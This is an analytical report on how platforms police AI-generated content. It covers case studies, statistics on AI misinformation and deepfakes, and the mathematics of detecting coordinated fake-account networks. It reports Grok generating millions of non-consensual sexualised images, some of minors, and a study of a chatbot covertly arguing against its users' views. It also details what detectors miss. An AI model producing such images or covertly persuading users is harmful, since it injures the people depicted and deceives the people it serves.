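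In November, LinkedIn began ranking suspected AI comments lower. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*, reports that in tests this cut views of what the company calls "slop comments" by more than 20%. The measure would make the personas in case B less visible without anyone having to prove that one person ran them. It would do the same to the volunteers in case D, who also used AI to draft their messages. A mistake does less damage than it would under a removal rule, since anyone who scrolls down can still see a wrongly demoted comment. But commenters may not know that LinkedIn has demoted them, and if they don't, they can't complain.

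### Whether several tests mean inconsistent enforcement

Critics can object that a platform with several tests will use whichever one gives the result it wants. The Haifa video might look like an example to a user, since it stayed up under Meta's content rules and was later removed because of the accounts behind it. A government that disliked a post but could not get it removed as false might press the platform to find fault with the account instead.

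If a platform publishes which test it applied and what harm the test is for, the user can contest a specific finding, for example that his account is fake. The platform would also have to stay within the purpose of each rule, so it could not use a coordination rule against a single sincere critic. Even then, it could still choose whose accounts to investigate.

A single test doesn't guarantee consistency either. Facebook had one rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour when douek and McGregor complained that nobody could predict how platforms would apply such rules. Article 50 starts from one fact, whether the content came from AI, yet it can require a label on one copy of a war clip and not on another, depending on who earns money from it. Both problems come from a vague or awkward boundary, which a rulebook with one test can have as easily as one with three.

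Errors are a more serious problem because they accumulate. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of innocent accounts, and their errors are independent, a platform that runs all three on everyone will wrongly flag about 3% of innocent accounts. The platform could instead run each detector only where the relevant harm is plausible, for example by looking for false crowds in political debates but not in a knitting group. It would then wrongly flag fewer innocent accounts but miss more of the manipulation.

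Overlapping laws create a similar risk for companies, because an AI tool inside a large platform can come under both the AI Act and the DSA. The European Union regulation therefore requires authorities to take account of any final fine the same provider has already received for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

### Strangers who all do the same thing

Case C remains the weak point of this position. The harm comes from the volume of false war footage, together with a platform that recommends it and sometimes pays for it. Deleting all but one of the clips would remove most of the harm, so it does not come from any single clip. The strangers posting them are already real and independent, with no hidden sponsor.

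TikTok's approach would catch some of these people. If a few hundred dedicated accounts produce most of the views, which AI Forensics' findings suggest is possible, a platform could reduce how much of this content people see by acting against those accounts alone. Nobody has shown that war clips follow this pattern. If thousands of people each post one or two clips among their ordinary posts, no account will look dedicated to war clips.

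A rule like Snapchat's would reach the occasional poster because it applies to each video. It would also stop the platform from recommending harmless AI cartoons. And someone could try to evade it by cutting a few seconds of real footage into a clip, which might make the clip more deceptive.

The systemic-risk duties of the DSA fit the case better than any test of posts or posters. The European Commission can examine whether a platform's recommendations and payments contributed to the flood of false footage, without having to show that any of the strangers did wrong. But the Act does not specify how much false footage is too much, and these duties do not cover smaller platforms. Platforms normally assess their risks once a year, so the fighting may be over before the next assessment. A crisis procedure lets the Commission demand faster action, but only when events seriously threaten public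 security or public health in the EU, which a distant war may not do.

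## How much harm comes from people acting alone

Supporters and critics of coordination rules disagree partly about how much of the harm from AI-generated content comes from people acting alone. The larger that share, the more harm the rules miss. A researcher could measure it with a representative sample of harmful posts and reliable information about who was behind each one, but the existing data don't provide both. Large collections of AI-generated posts record which account posted each item but not who ran the account, while studies of influence operations start from accounts that investigators have already linked.

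### Misleading AI posts on X

The most useful baseline comes from Community Notes, X's system that lets users write corrections to other people's posts. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received such a note. A language model read the notes and identified 6,024 of the posts, or 7.33%, as AI-generated.

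AI-generated misleading posts tended to come from smaller and newer accounts than other misleading posts did. These accounts still had 596,041 followers on average, against 881,884 for the others, though a few celebrities can raise such averages a great deal. Accounts that posted AI-generated misinformation had an average of 1.44 such posts each in the data, compared with 2.43 per account for other misinformation. The 6,024 AI-generated posts therefore came from about 4,200 accounts.

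The AI-generated posts also spread further, receiving about 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views after Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for topic, media type, follower count and several other factors. But the language model rated 77% of them as having low believability, against 62% of the other posts. It also put more of them in the lowest category for potential harm, 38% against 28%. Human coders who compared pairs of posts mostly agreed with its ratings. Nearly a fifth of the AI-generated posts were about entertainment, roughly twice the share among the other posts. The model rated about 5% of each group as highly harmful, or fewer than 300 AI-generated posts in two years.

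Thousands of accounts appeared once or twice, which suggests scattered authors. If a few persistent networks had produced most of this material, the same accounts should have appeared repeatedly. But this pattern isn't proof, because small accounts can be fake. If each of the 40 personas in case B had posted one AI-generated picture, the data would show 40 authors with one post each, even though a single operator ran them all. Drolsbach and colleagues did not test whether accounts were fake or linked.

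The gap between 1.44 and 2.43 may also come partly from how the researchers divided the posts. Someone who posted nine miscaptioned photographs and one AI-generated image would count as an author with nine posts in one group and an author with one post in the other. The group with the rarer kind of post will tend to have fewer posts per author, even if the same people post both kinds.

More recent data show that AI-generated material has become more common. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) analysed Community Notes about images and videos up to January 2026. AI-generated content made up 16.3% of the image entries and 12.8% of the video entries, and its volume was rising, especially for video. These figures are not directly comparable with 7.33%, since they leave out posts without pictures and include notes that raters never found helpful. AI-generated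 images were 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1% of posts as among all image posts. But real images and videos with false captions remained far more common, making up 60% of the image entries and 76% of the video entries.

European fact-checkers report a similar share. In a November 2025 brief, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) counted 210 articles about AI-generated disinformation out of 1,722, or 12%, which was then a record. In July 2026 EDMO (2026) reported a share of 15%, but the number of articles was again 210, and the share was higher only because fact-checkers had published fewer articles overall. EDMO thought the latest monthly rise probably came from a craze for AI-made "fan cams" of the men's football World Cup, many of them sexualised. Such a craze is parallel behaviour, so a coordination rule would not apply to it.

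### The Grok episode

The largest known burst of harmful AI-generated images also began as a craze. On X, users can reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to change it. Grok then posts the result publicly in the same thread. On 31 December 2025 Musk, who also owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, roughly 14 times its total for the previous nine days.

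The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period and classed about 65% as sexualised. The CCDH counted as sexualised any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests a total of about 23,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the CCDH had not looked at users' requests. The CCDH therefore could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones, and it did not assess consent.

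The New York Times counted only images of women. Its reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Neither estimate measures the number of victims, since users could ask for many pictures of the same person. Still, the scale was new, as Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted about 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

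X reduced the number of images by restricting the tool. Around 9 January it limited Grok's image features on the platform to paying users, and the volume fell sharply. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

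As far as anyone has shown, these people acted in parallel without coordinating. Neither investigation reported an organiser or a common plan. The surge followed one famous user's post, and the results were public, so people could see what worked and try it on a photograph of their choice. A rule against networks of fake accounts would have covered almost none of this, because people could make the requests from their ordinary accounts and Grok posted the pictures for them.

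We can't tell from the size of the surge how many people took part, because a few users could have made a large share of the requests. The best evidence on this comes from the weeks after the restrictions. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected roughly 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and were able to examine 50,041 in which it had made an image. A model flagged possible cases and a person reviewed each one, confirming 1,526, or about 3% of the 50,041, in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. X's restrictions had therefore not ended the practice.

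These 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Of those users, 669 appeared only once, but the other 170 were responsible for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%, so both descriptions of the problem are partly right. If X had banned every user after their first confirmed case, the 839 first cases, or 55% of the total, would still have occurred. This probably underestimates the effect of bans, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations and some of the users who appeared once must have made other requests.

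Fontana and colleagues could only infer that the people in the pictures had not consented. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person shown, and in the other 1,469 the user referred to someone else. About 86% of the conversations targeted a single person, and about 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The model classed nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, but its labels for people's public roles matched those of human reviewers only 52% of the time. The study does not establish whether one person ran several of the 839 accounts, but this matters less here than in case B because each picture harms the person in it regardless of how many accounts the requester has.

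### Databases of deepfake incidents

A database that recorded who made each deepfake would answer the question more directly. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, which introduced the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database (2024), explained that earlier collections mostly served to improve detection technology. That work requires knowing whether a video is fake, but not who made it.

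The clearest figures on who makes AI-generated content concern elections. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (International Panel on the Information Environment, 2025) covers 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents, foreign actors 20%, and other sources 9%. The remaining 46% had no known source.

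Private individuals acting alone could be among the "other" or unknown sources, so their share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 55%. Covert operators try to stay unknown, so an unknown source is not evidence of a lone author. Among the incidents with a known source, candidates and parties account for about 46% and foreign actors for about 37%. A campaign that openly publishes its own AI-generated advertisement is neither a person acting alone nor an influence operation, so a good part of this material fits neither side of the dispute.

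IPIE (2025) compiled the incidents from media reports around the world, and a scientific panel vetted them. Journalists are more likely to report a foreign plot than a joke by an unknown voter, so the database probably understates the share of incidents that came from ordinary people. It also counts each incident once, whether it reached a hundred people or a million.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) gives more detail about individual fakes, covering 112 that Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, examined between January 2025 and March 2026. Material that AI had made, or probably made, accounted for 24% of Full Fact's checks in that period, up from 8% a year earlier. The people who spread it included political supporters, public figures, parodists and scammers, but the study does not give a percentage for each group.

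Many of the fakes that looked separate announced invented restrictions or charges, such as a fine for using the heating after 9pm, with similar backgrounds and voiceovers. The researchers thought the same or related people might have made several of them, and that teams working for money had probably made at least some of the partisan material. If twenty accounts each post one such video, an outsider who sees only the videos cannot easily tell whether they come from twenty people copying a popular format or from one small business.

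The study also shows that view counts are a poor measure of harm. Full Fact's staff judged that 46 of the 112 fakes, or 41%, could contribute to a specific harm such as financial loss, abuse or violence. Twenty-two of the 112 had at least a million views, but more than half of those had little or no potential to cause such harm, often because viewers could not act on the false belief in any way that mattered. A fake video of a Conservative MP defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament.

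No sexual fakes appeared among the 112. Full Fact chooses claims that matter to public debate, and a picture like the one in case A contains no such claim. Community Notes probably miss most such pictures too, because the notes exist to correct misleading posts and few people would write one about an unknown woman. An estimate of the share of harm from people acting alone that relied on these sources would leave out the kind of harm for which such people are most clearly responsible.

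### What coordinated operations achieve

Coordinated operations can produce an enormous amount of material, as the French advertising agency did for its fake news sites. DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns change public opinion.

Most of the operations that companies have measured, including the French agency's, reached few people. Large exceptions include the deceptive Facebook networks around the 2020 US election and the operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. An average across operations would therefore be of little use in predicting the danger from the next one. Investigators can also measure only the operations they find, and an operation may succeed partly because nobody has found it.

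The studies of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign and of the 2020 networks found no clear effect on the people who saw the posts. But these operations predate current AI tools, and neither study tested the false-consensus argument.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion by a current AI system. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The other two groups used a chatbot that had not been told to do this. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot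 that openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the two effects amounted to 1 and 21 percentage points of support. The 1-point estimate has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert campaign may have had no effect on that question. The researchers measured the 21 points straight after the conversation, so some of that change may have faded later.

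The covert version failed partly because 40% of the covert group never saw a mention of basic income, although Velez and colleagues picked a topic that would come up easily and added features to the chatbot's home page to encourage talk about economics. Even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about something else is a weak form of persuasion. Participants in the covert group were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

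This experiment tested what a chatbot company could do to its own users. It did not test what fake accounts can do to strangers. The experiment used a single chatbot, whereas the personas in case B work by making a view look common, so a network of fake accounts might have an effect that this design could not detect. The network would also be at a disadvantage, because participants had used the chatbot for a month before it began to argue with them, and most people have no reason to trust an unfamiliar account. The result shows that a system able to persuade people in a direct conversation may still achieve little when it has to wait for an opening. An operator whose personas draw people into long exchanges might do better, but would first have to find people willing to talk. Velez and colleagues add that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

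### The answer depends on the harm

The share of harm that coordination rules miss has to be worked out separately for each kind of harm, because a fake nude, a stolen pension and a misled voter cannot sensibly be added together.

Rules on coordination miss most of the harm from sexual images. The Grok figures support this, and so do cases outside the large platforms. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) describes a wave of deepfakes in August 2024 that affected more than 500 South Korean schools and thousands of victims. Over 80% of the identified suspects were minors, though the true proportion could be lower because children may be easier to identify than careful adults. The pictures mostly circulated in encrypted group chats, which a social network would not see. Some of these pupils were not strictly acting alone, since members of a chat can choose a victim together. But they were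 real pupils who knew one another, so a rule that depends on false identities would not cover them.

Raza considers sexual images made by the victims' peers the largest observed deepfake harm by number of victims. This ranking is approximate because Raza's paper draws on sources that count different things and argues for a change in research priorities. Researchers have paid this harm little attention. Of 389 papers on detecting a specific kind of deepfake, Raza classed 276 as dealing mainly with videos of public figures and one mainly with sexual images made by peers.

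Coordination rules also miss much of the fraud, but for a different reason. Platforms detect coordination by comparing accounts, and a fraudster can telephone a victim without using a social media account. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was an AI-generated imitation. Criminals also clone the voices of relatives and ask families for money by telephone. Raza does not report how many of these fraudsters work alone, and many may belong to organised gangs, but platforms can miss a gang's telephone calls too. The rule is more useful against scammers who advertise through many fake profiles on one network.

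Hoaxes during wars and disasters come from both coordinated operations and people acting alone, and the available data don't show which produce more. The 31 hacked accounts that posted AI-made war videos on X were part of one man's operation, and the page behind the Haifa video had connections to other accounts that broke Meta's rules. But anyone can make a similar clip to try to earn money from views, as the strangers in case C do. A coordination rule would remove some of the most productive accounts but leave that incentive in place for everyone else, so the total number of hoaxes might not fall much if other people replaced the lost ones.

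Coordination rules cover more in elections than in any other area. Foreign actors were responsible for at least a fifth of the incidents in the IPIE's database, and covert operations were probably also behind some of the incidents with no known source. The harm is harder to demonstrate. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a national election in 2024. The most cited possible exception is an audio recording that appeared in Slovakia in September 2023, during the pre-election ban on campaign coverage. A fake of a politician can also do harm unrelated to the election result, as the video of the Scottish councillor did.

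Researchers have struggled to measure the size of the harm that gives coordination rules their strongest justification. The clearest evidence of injury involves pictures that one person can request in a single sentence. Better evidence about false consensus could change this assessment. If experiments showed that a few dozen convincing personas reliably mislead people about what their neighbours believe, case B would be a much greater threat to election campaigns than the studies of votes and opinions suggest.

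## How coordinated accounts are detected

To remove the 40 personas in case B, a platform first has to find them. Each profile and comment may look ordinary, so investigators compare accounts with one another. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out a general procedure that much later work builds on. They assume that authentic users act more or less independently and look for groups of accounts that do not.

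### From posts to clusters

Investigators first guess what the operators are doing, then choose a trace, a record of behaviour that would reveal it. If the operators seem to be promoting a website, the trace might be the links that accounts share. Other traces include reposts, hashtags, images, wording, posting times and username changes. By tracking username changes, Pacheco and colleagues found six Twitter accounts that had passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and had tried to raise money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents.

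Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to paraphrase their posts with language models but keep the same hashtags to reach the same audiences. In data from the 2018 US midterm elections, they therefore looked for accounts that had posted the same long sequence of hashtags on the same day.

The software then links each account to the items it used, leaving out accounts with too little activity to compare. This connects any two accounts that used the same item, even if neither has followed or replied to the other. The software scores how similar each pair of accounts is, discards the weak ties and identifies the clusters that remain. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect those clusters.

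Popular items would distort these scores if they counted as much as rare ones. Thousands of unconnected people may use an election hashtag, but few will come across the same obscure link. Many methods therefore weight each item by its inverse document frequency, or idf. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use this formula:

idf = ln(1 + N/n)

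Here N is the number of accounts, n is the number that used the item, and ln is the natural logarithm. Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag used by 500 has a weight of ln(3), or 1.10. A link used by only 5 has a weight of ln(201), or 5.30.

Each account now has a list of numbers, one for each item, showing how often it used the item multiplied by the item's weight. The usual way to compare two such lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

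similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two accounts' numbers for each item and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 0 means the accounts have no items in common, and a score of 1 means they used the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose two accounts both use the popular hashtag once, and each also posts a rare link that the other does not.

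| Item | Accounts using it, out of 1,000 | Weight | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtag | 500 | 1.10 | Used once | Used once |
| Link P | 5 | 5.30 | Used once | Not used |
| Link Q | 5 | 5.30 | Not used | Used once |

Without weights, the similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2), or 0.50. With weights, it is 1.10² / (1.10² + 5.30²), or about 0.04, because half of all users also share the one thing these accounts have in common. If the accounts had instead posted the same rare link and two different popular hashtags, the weighted similarity would have been 0.96.

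### Time limits and cut-offs

Many people share the same news story, but few repeatedly do so within moments of each other. In *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues used this pattern to detect coordinated accounts, studying political news that Facebook pages, groups and verified profiles shared before Italy's 2018 general election and the 2019 European election.

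The researchers used the data to set a threshold for near-simultaneous sharing. They took the 10% of links with the shortest gap between the first and second share, and calculated the median time these links took to reach half of all their shares. They then kept only the pages, groups and profiles that had shared links within that time more than four times in 2018 or more than three times in 2019. This left 24 networks with 82 members in 2018, and 92 networks with 606 members in 2019.

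Other researchers choose the time limit themselves. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) surveys 125 papers and lists limits from one second to more than a week. Short limits suit automated accounts, but detecting loosely organised people requires longer ones. The start of each period also matters. If software divides the day into separate hours, it will miss two posts made at 10:59 and 11:01 but match two made at 10:01 and 10:58. Overlapping periods can solve this, though they take more computing.

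The cut-off for a strong tie is often just as arbitrary. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 1% of ties when they compared images and the strongest 0.5% when they compared retweets. A percentage cut-off always keeps some pairs of accounts, even when the accounts are unconnected, because some pairs will be more alike than the rest.

Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, treat coordination as a matter of degree. They linked 10,782 highly active accounts by the similarity of their retweets, then removed the weakest ties in steps and recorded which groups remained. The cluster of Labour supporters shrank steadily, but a small group protesting against the loan charge, a tax measure aimed at disguised pay, kept most of its members until only the strongest 10% of ties were left.

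For comparison, applying the single similarity cut-off of 0.9 that Pacheco and colleagues had used in a similar analysis left only six ties in the entire network. A sliding scale preserves much more information, but a platform still has to decide how much coordination justifies suspending an account.

### What chance would produce

Two accounts can look alike because both are very active. People who each use hashtags hundreds of times in the same debate will probably use most of the popular ones, in similar proportions. Silva and colleagues account for this with a null model, a simulation that keeps accounts as active and items as popular as in the real data but randomizes who used what.

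Silva and colleagues started from a two-column list in which each row shows an account and an item it used. Shuffling the item column keeps each account's number of uses and each item's popularity the same, but breaks any connection between particular accounts and items. This let them see how similar two accounts would be by chance. Repeating the full shuffle for every comparison would have taken too much computing, so they approximated it by drawing items at random from the list. They made 100,000 draws for each combination of activity levels.

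They then calculate a p-value, which is roughly how often chance alone would make two accounts at least as similar as the real pair:

p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)

B is the number of draws, and β is the number that produced a similarity at least as high as the real one. If 499 of the 100,000 draws did so, p would be about 0.005, and the pair's similarity would be hard to explain by activity and popularity.

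A fixed cut-off misleads because very active accounts can look similar by chance. In hashtag data from a Cuban influence operation, the median similarity expected by chance for two equally active accounts was about 0.2 if each had used hashtags ten times and above 0.9 if each had used them 500 times. Silva and colleagues describe two real pairs that both had a similarity of about 0.74, so a platform that flagged every pair above 0.7 would have flagged both. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, which means that such a high similarity was unlikely to arise by chance. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, which means that accounts with their level of activity would usually be even more alike by chance.

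This null model doesn't account for shared interests. Two birdwatchers who have never met may share the same obscure links, and their similarity will be improbable under the model. The model also ignores timing and estimates an item's popularity from data that may include the operation's own posts. It can't assess accounts that post very little, because a trace counts only if the account has at least ten relevant posts and ten different items. In one dataset on a Chinese operation, only 124 of the 699 accounts met this standard for any trace.

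Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, apply similar reasoning to timing. They measure how soon one account acts after another on the same item, which avoids a fixed time limit. They then randomise the times in four ways, each of which allows for a different amount of innocent synchrony:

- The simplest null model spreads actions evenly over the whole period of the data, so two people who are awake at the same hours may look coordinated.
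- A slightly stricter one keeps each account's actions between its first and last recorded activity.
- Another keeps the date of each action but redraws the hour from the account's usual habits on that day of the week.
- The last redraws the times from the moments when anyone acted on that item, so a rush to a viral post is not suspicious in itself.

The last model suits case C, where strangers hurry to join a trend, but it could fail in case B. If the 40 personas are almost the only accounts that share a link, their burst of activity becomes the normal pattern for that link, and the model will not flag it as unusual. For most of the seven traces that Iannucci and colleagues studied, the choice of null model changed how detectable an operation appeared to be.

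They also warn that a tight cluster doesn't prove coordination, because standard clustering software finds groups even when accounts act independently. They cite a study that rechecked claims of coordination between different states' influence operations. After adding ordinary accounts for comparison, the study found no statistical evidence for those claims.

### Combining weak evidence

A careful operator may leave only faint signs of coordination in any one type of activity. Silva and colleagues therefore calculate separate p-values for each pair of accounts' reposts, hashtags and links. They compare two ways of scoring the pair, taking the smallest p-value or multiplying all three. A pair with p-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.10 scores 0.04 by the smallest value but 0.0002 by multiplication. A pair with values of 0.01, 1 and 1 scores 0.01 either way. Lower scores are more suspicious, so multiplication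 ranks the pair with three weak signs above the pair with one stronger sign, and taking the smallest value reverses that order.

The software then combines each account's pair scores into a single score for that account. It can again take the smallest score or multiply them all together. It can also discard weak ties and count those that remain, or give more weight to ties with well-connected accounts.

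The combined scores can rank accounts for investigation, but they are not probabilities, partly because the traces overlap. A single post may contain both a link and a hashtag. Multiplying p-values also makes accounts with many partners look more suspicious. If an account has 20 partners and an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 with each, the product is about one in a million. Iannucci and colleagues use Fisher's method to combine the p-values for the items that a pair shares, which adjusts for the number of p-values. Fisher's method would give the same 20 values a combined p-value of about 0.93, though it assumes that the values are independent.

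Testing many pairs of accounts can produce false positives even when each p-value is valid. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so about 5,000 of them would have p-values below 0.01 by chance. A group can still stand out when its individual pairs do not. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair a score of −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero if only chance is at work. They call the average score of coordinated pairs the signal strength and calculate how high it must be for a group of k accounts to be detectable among n.

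If the 40 personas are hidden among 10,000 accounts, a search through every possible group of 40 needs a signal of about 0.75. This comes from the formula for large populations, 2 × √(ln(n/k) / (k − 1)), where n is the number of accounts and k is the group size. At that strength, half of the pairs of personas would have p-values above roughly 0.3 and look quite ordinary. But no computer could check all of the more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible groups, and faster methods need a larger group or a stronger signal. Using several independent and equally informative traces divides the required signal by the square root of their number, so four traces halve it.

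### Matching posts by meaning

Software that looks for copied text misses a campaign that rewords every message. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) points out that a language model can also translate each message at no cost.

One response is to compare the meanings of posts. A language model can convert a post into a text embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and some of its context. *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) describes how researchers compare embeddings with cosine similarity, the same measure they use for shared items. "The new tax will ruin small shops" and "Corner stores won't survive this levy" have almost no words in common, but their embeddings should be close. A multilingual model can also give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so software can match a Russian post with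 an English version.

Researchers still have to decide how similar posts must be to count as a match. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) uses a similarity threshold of 0.82 to allow for paraphrases. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) averages the similarity of two accounts' posts over one-day periods and requires at least 0.95. It then keeps only the 0.5% of accounts best connected to other well-connected accounts. These thresholds are not interchangeable, partly because the studies use different embedding models.

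Cinus and colleagues compared the meaning of posts only within each platform, because a Telegram chat and a post on X differ too much in length and style. They connected accounts on different platforms through shared links, which look the same everywhere. In data from May and June 2024, before the US presidential election, they found accounts on Telegram and X that systematically promoted Russian-affiliated media.

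Detecting copied images requires a similar approach, because an operator can crop or brighten a picture to make a new file. Pacheco and colleagues compared the mix of colours in each image, which let them match altered copies. In tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, one cluster of accounts posted 59 versions of essentially the same picture.

Detecting coordination by comparing the meaning of posts makes the rules less neutral about what people say. The software groups people by the opinions they express, even though it does not check whether their posts are true. Forty people who sincerely oppose a tax will also write posts with similar meanings. Counting only posts published close together excludes some of these coincidences, but not when a news event prompts everyone to comment at once.

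### What only platforms can see

Outside researchers mostly work with public posts, and most of the studies that Mannocci and colleagues surveyed used data from Twitter, now X. Platforms can also record data such as the device and internet connection an account uses to log in and the bank card used to pay for its advertisements.

The standard method can treat a device like a hashtag. Among a million accounts, a phone used by 40 of them would have a weight of about 10.1, while a mobile network's shared internet address used by 20,000 would have a weight of only 3.9. The 40 personas in case B would still share a phone however much they varied their wording. To hide this link, the operator would need to use separate devices or disguise the one he has.

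Log-in data can mislead too. Family members may share a tablet, and an honest marketing agency may log in to dozens of clients' accounts from one office. Platforms also see only the payments that pass through them, so their billing records would not have shown that someone was paying the Phoenix teenagers. Because platforms rarely publish this evidence, outsiders usually have to trust their conclusions.

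### Coordination without deceit

Mannocci and colleagues distinguish detecting coordination in what accounts do from characterising the accounts, which means finding out who is behind them, what they want and whether they cause harm. A high coordination score does not establish any of these. Some protesters in the Arab Spring hid their identities to escape government surveillance, so they were inauthentic but largely harmless. Members of a hate group may coordinate under their real names and do a great deal of harm.

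After software detects coordination, someone still has to decide whether the posts are acceptable. In the hashtag search by Pacheco and colleagues, the largest cluster on 22 October 2018 contained 404 accounts that had posted through "Backfire Trump", an app that tweeted at President Trump about deaths from gun violence in support of stricter gun laws. The software correctly identified the posts as coordinated, but some of their claims did not match the records of the Gun Violence Archive, a non-profit organisation. In the British data, the most coordinated communities were small groups of activists and political antagonists, not supporters of the main parties. One campaigned for women born in the 1950s who had lost out from changes to the state pension age.

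Researchers most often judge authenticity with a bot score, which estimates how automated an account is. Automation is a poor proxy for inauthenticity, because paid commenters are human and some bots are openly labeled as automated. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could check, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores. Nizzoli and colleagues found almost no correlation between coordination and automation.

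A platform can check whether accounts are authentic by using evidence such as log-ins, without judging their posts. To determine whether a network is harmful, it has to judge the posts too. Nearly all the measures of harm in the survey by Mannocci and colleagues depend on content, such as hateful language or links to unreliable news. Another common measure is how many of the accounts a platform later suspended, but a platform can't use this while it is still deciding which accounts to suspend.

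Giglietto and colleagues had to judge how pages presented themselves and whether the news they shared was reliable separately from their search for coordination. For the first judgement, they read profiles and looked at cover photos. In 2018, 44% of the coordinated networks consisted entirely of openly political pages, groups and profiles, while 27% consisted entirely of ones that presented themselves as non-political, for example as entertainment, but shared political news. For the second, they used fact-checkers' lists of problematic websites. These websites accounted for 39% of coordinated shares and 5% of other shares in 2018. In 2019 the figures were 4.87% and 4.53%, so coordination had become almost useless as a sign of unreliable news.

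## How often coordination detection is wrong

To count a detector's mistakes, researchers need to know which accounts really belong to an operation, and outsiders almost never know this. Most studies label accounts that a platform has removed as part of an operation and a sample of other accounts as genuine. If the platform missed an operation, any of that operation's accounts in the sample are wrongly labeled as genuine.

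### The test data

*Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote et al., 2024) describes a collection on which several research groups have since tested their detectors. The collection covers 26 operations that Twitter attributed to state actors, along with about 303,000 comparison accounts. The researchers found these accounts by searching for people who had used the same hashtag on the same day as an account in the operation, and collected up to 100 of each person's posts from that day.

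Some of the comparison accounts may themselves be coordinated. If an operation used the hashtag #crypto, for example, the comparison group might include a network of spam accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams. A detector that flagged the network would be correct, but the evaluation would count every account in it as a false positive. Such errors make the measured false positive rate higher than the true one.

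Other flaws in the data make detectors look more accurate than they are. Platforms remove the accounts they can find, so operations that hid well are missing from the accounts labeled as coordinated. Iannucci and colleagues raise this possibility because their simplest timing models, which ignore people's daily routines and viral posts, identified the operations best. Those operations had apparently made little effort to blend in.

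The records are also uneven, because the collection holds the full history of each removed account, sometimes many years, but usually only a short stretch of each comparison account's activity. When two accounts share a link an hour apart, it looks far less like a coincidence against several years of posts than against a single day. A timing test may therefore reflect how the researchers gathered the data as well as how the accounts behaved. The operations are also old; the Cuban one, for instance, ends in 2020, before today's AI writing tools.

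### Scores on known operations

Silva and colleagues tested their null model on nine of these operations, with about 152,000 accounts in total. They compared eight ways of combining the evidence. The best, which multiplies p-values across types of activity and then across an account's partners, had a mean AUC of about 0.75, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen account from an operation above a randomly chosen comparison account about three times in four.

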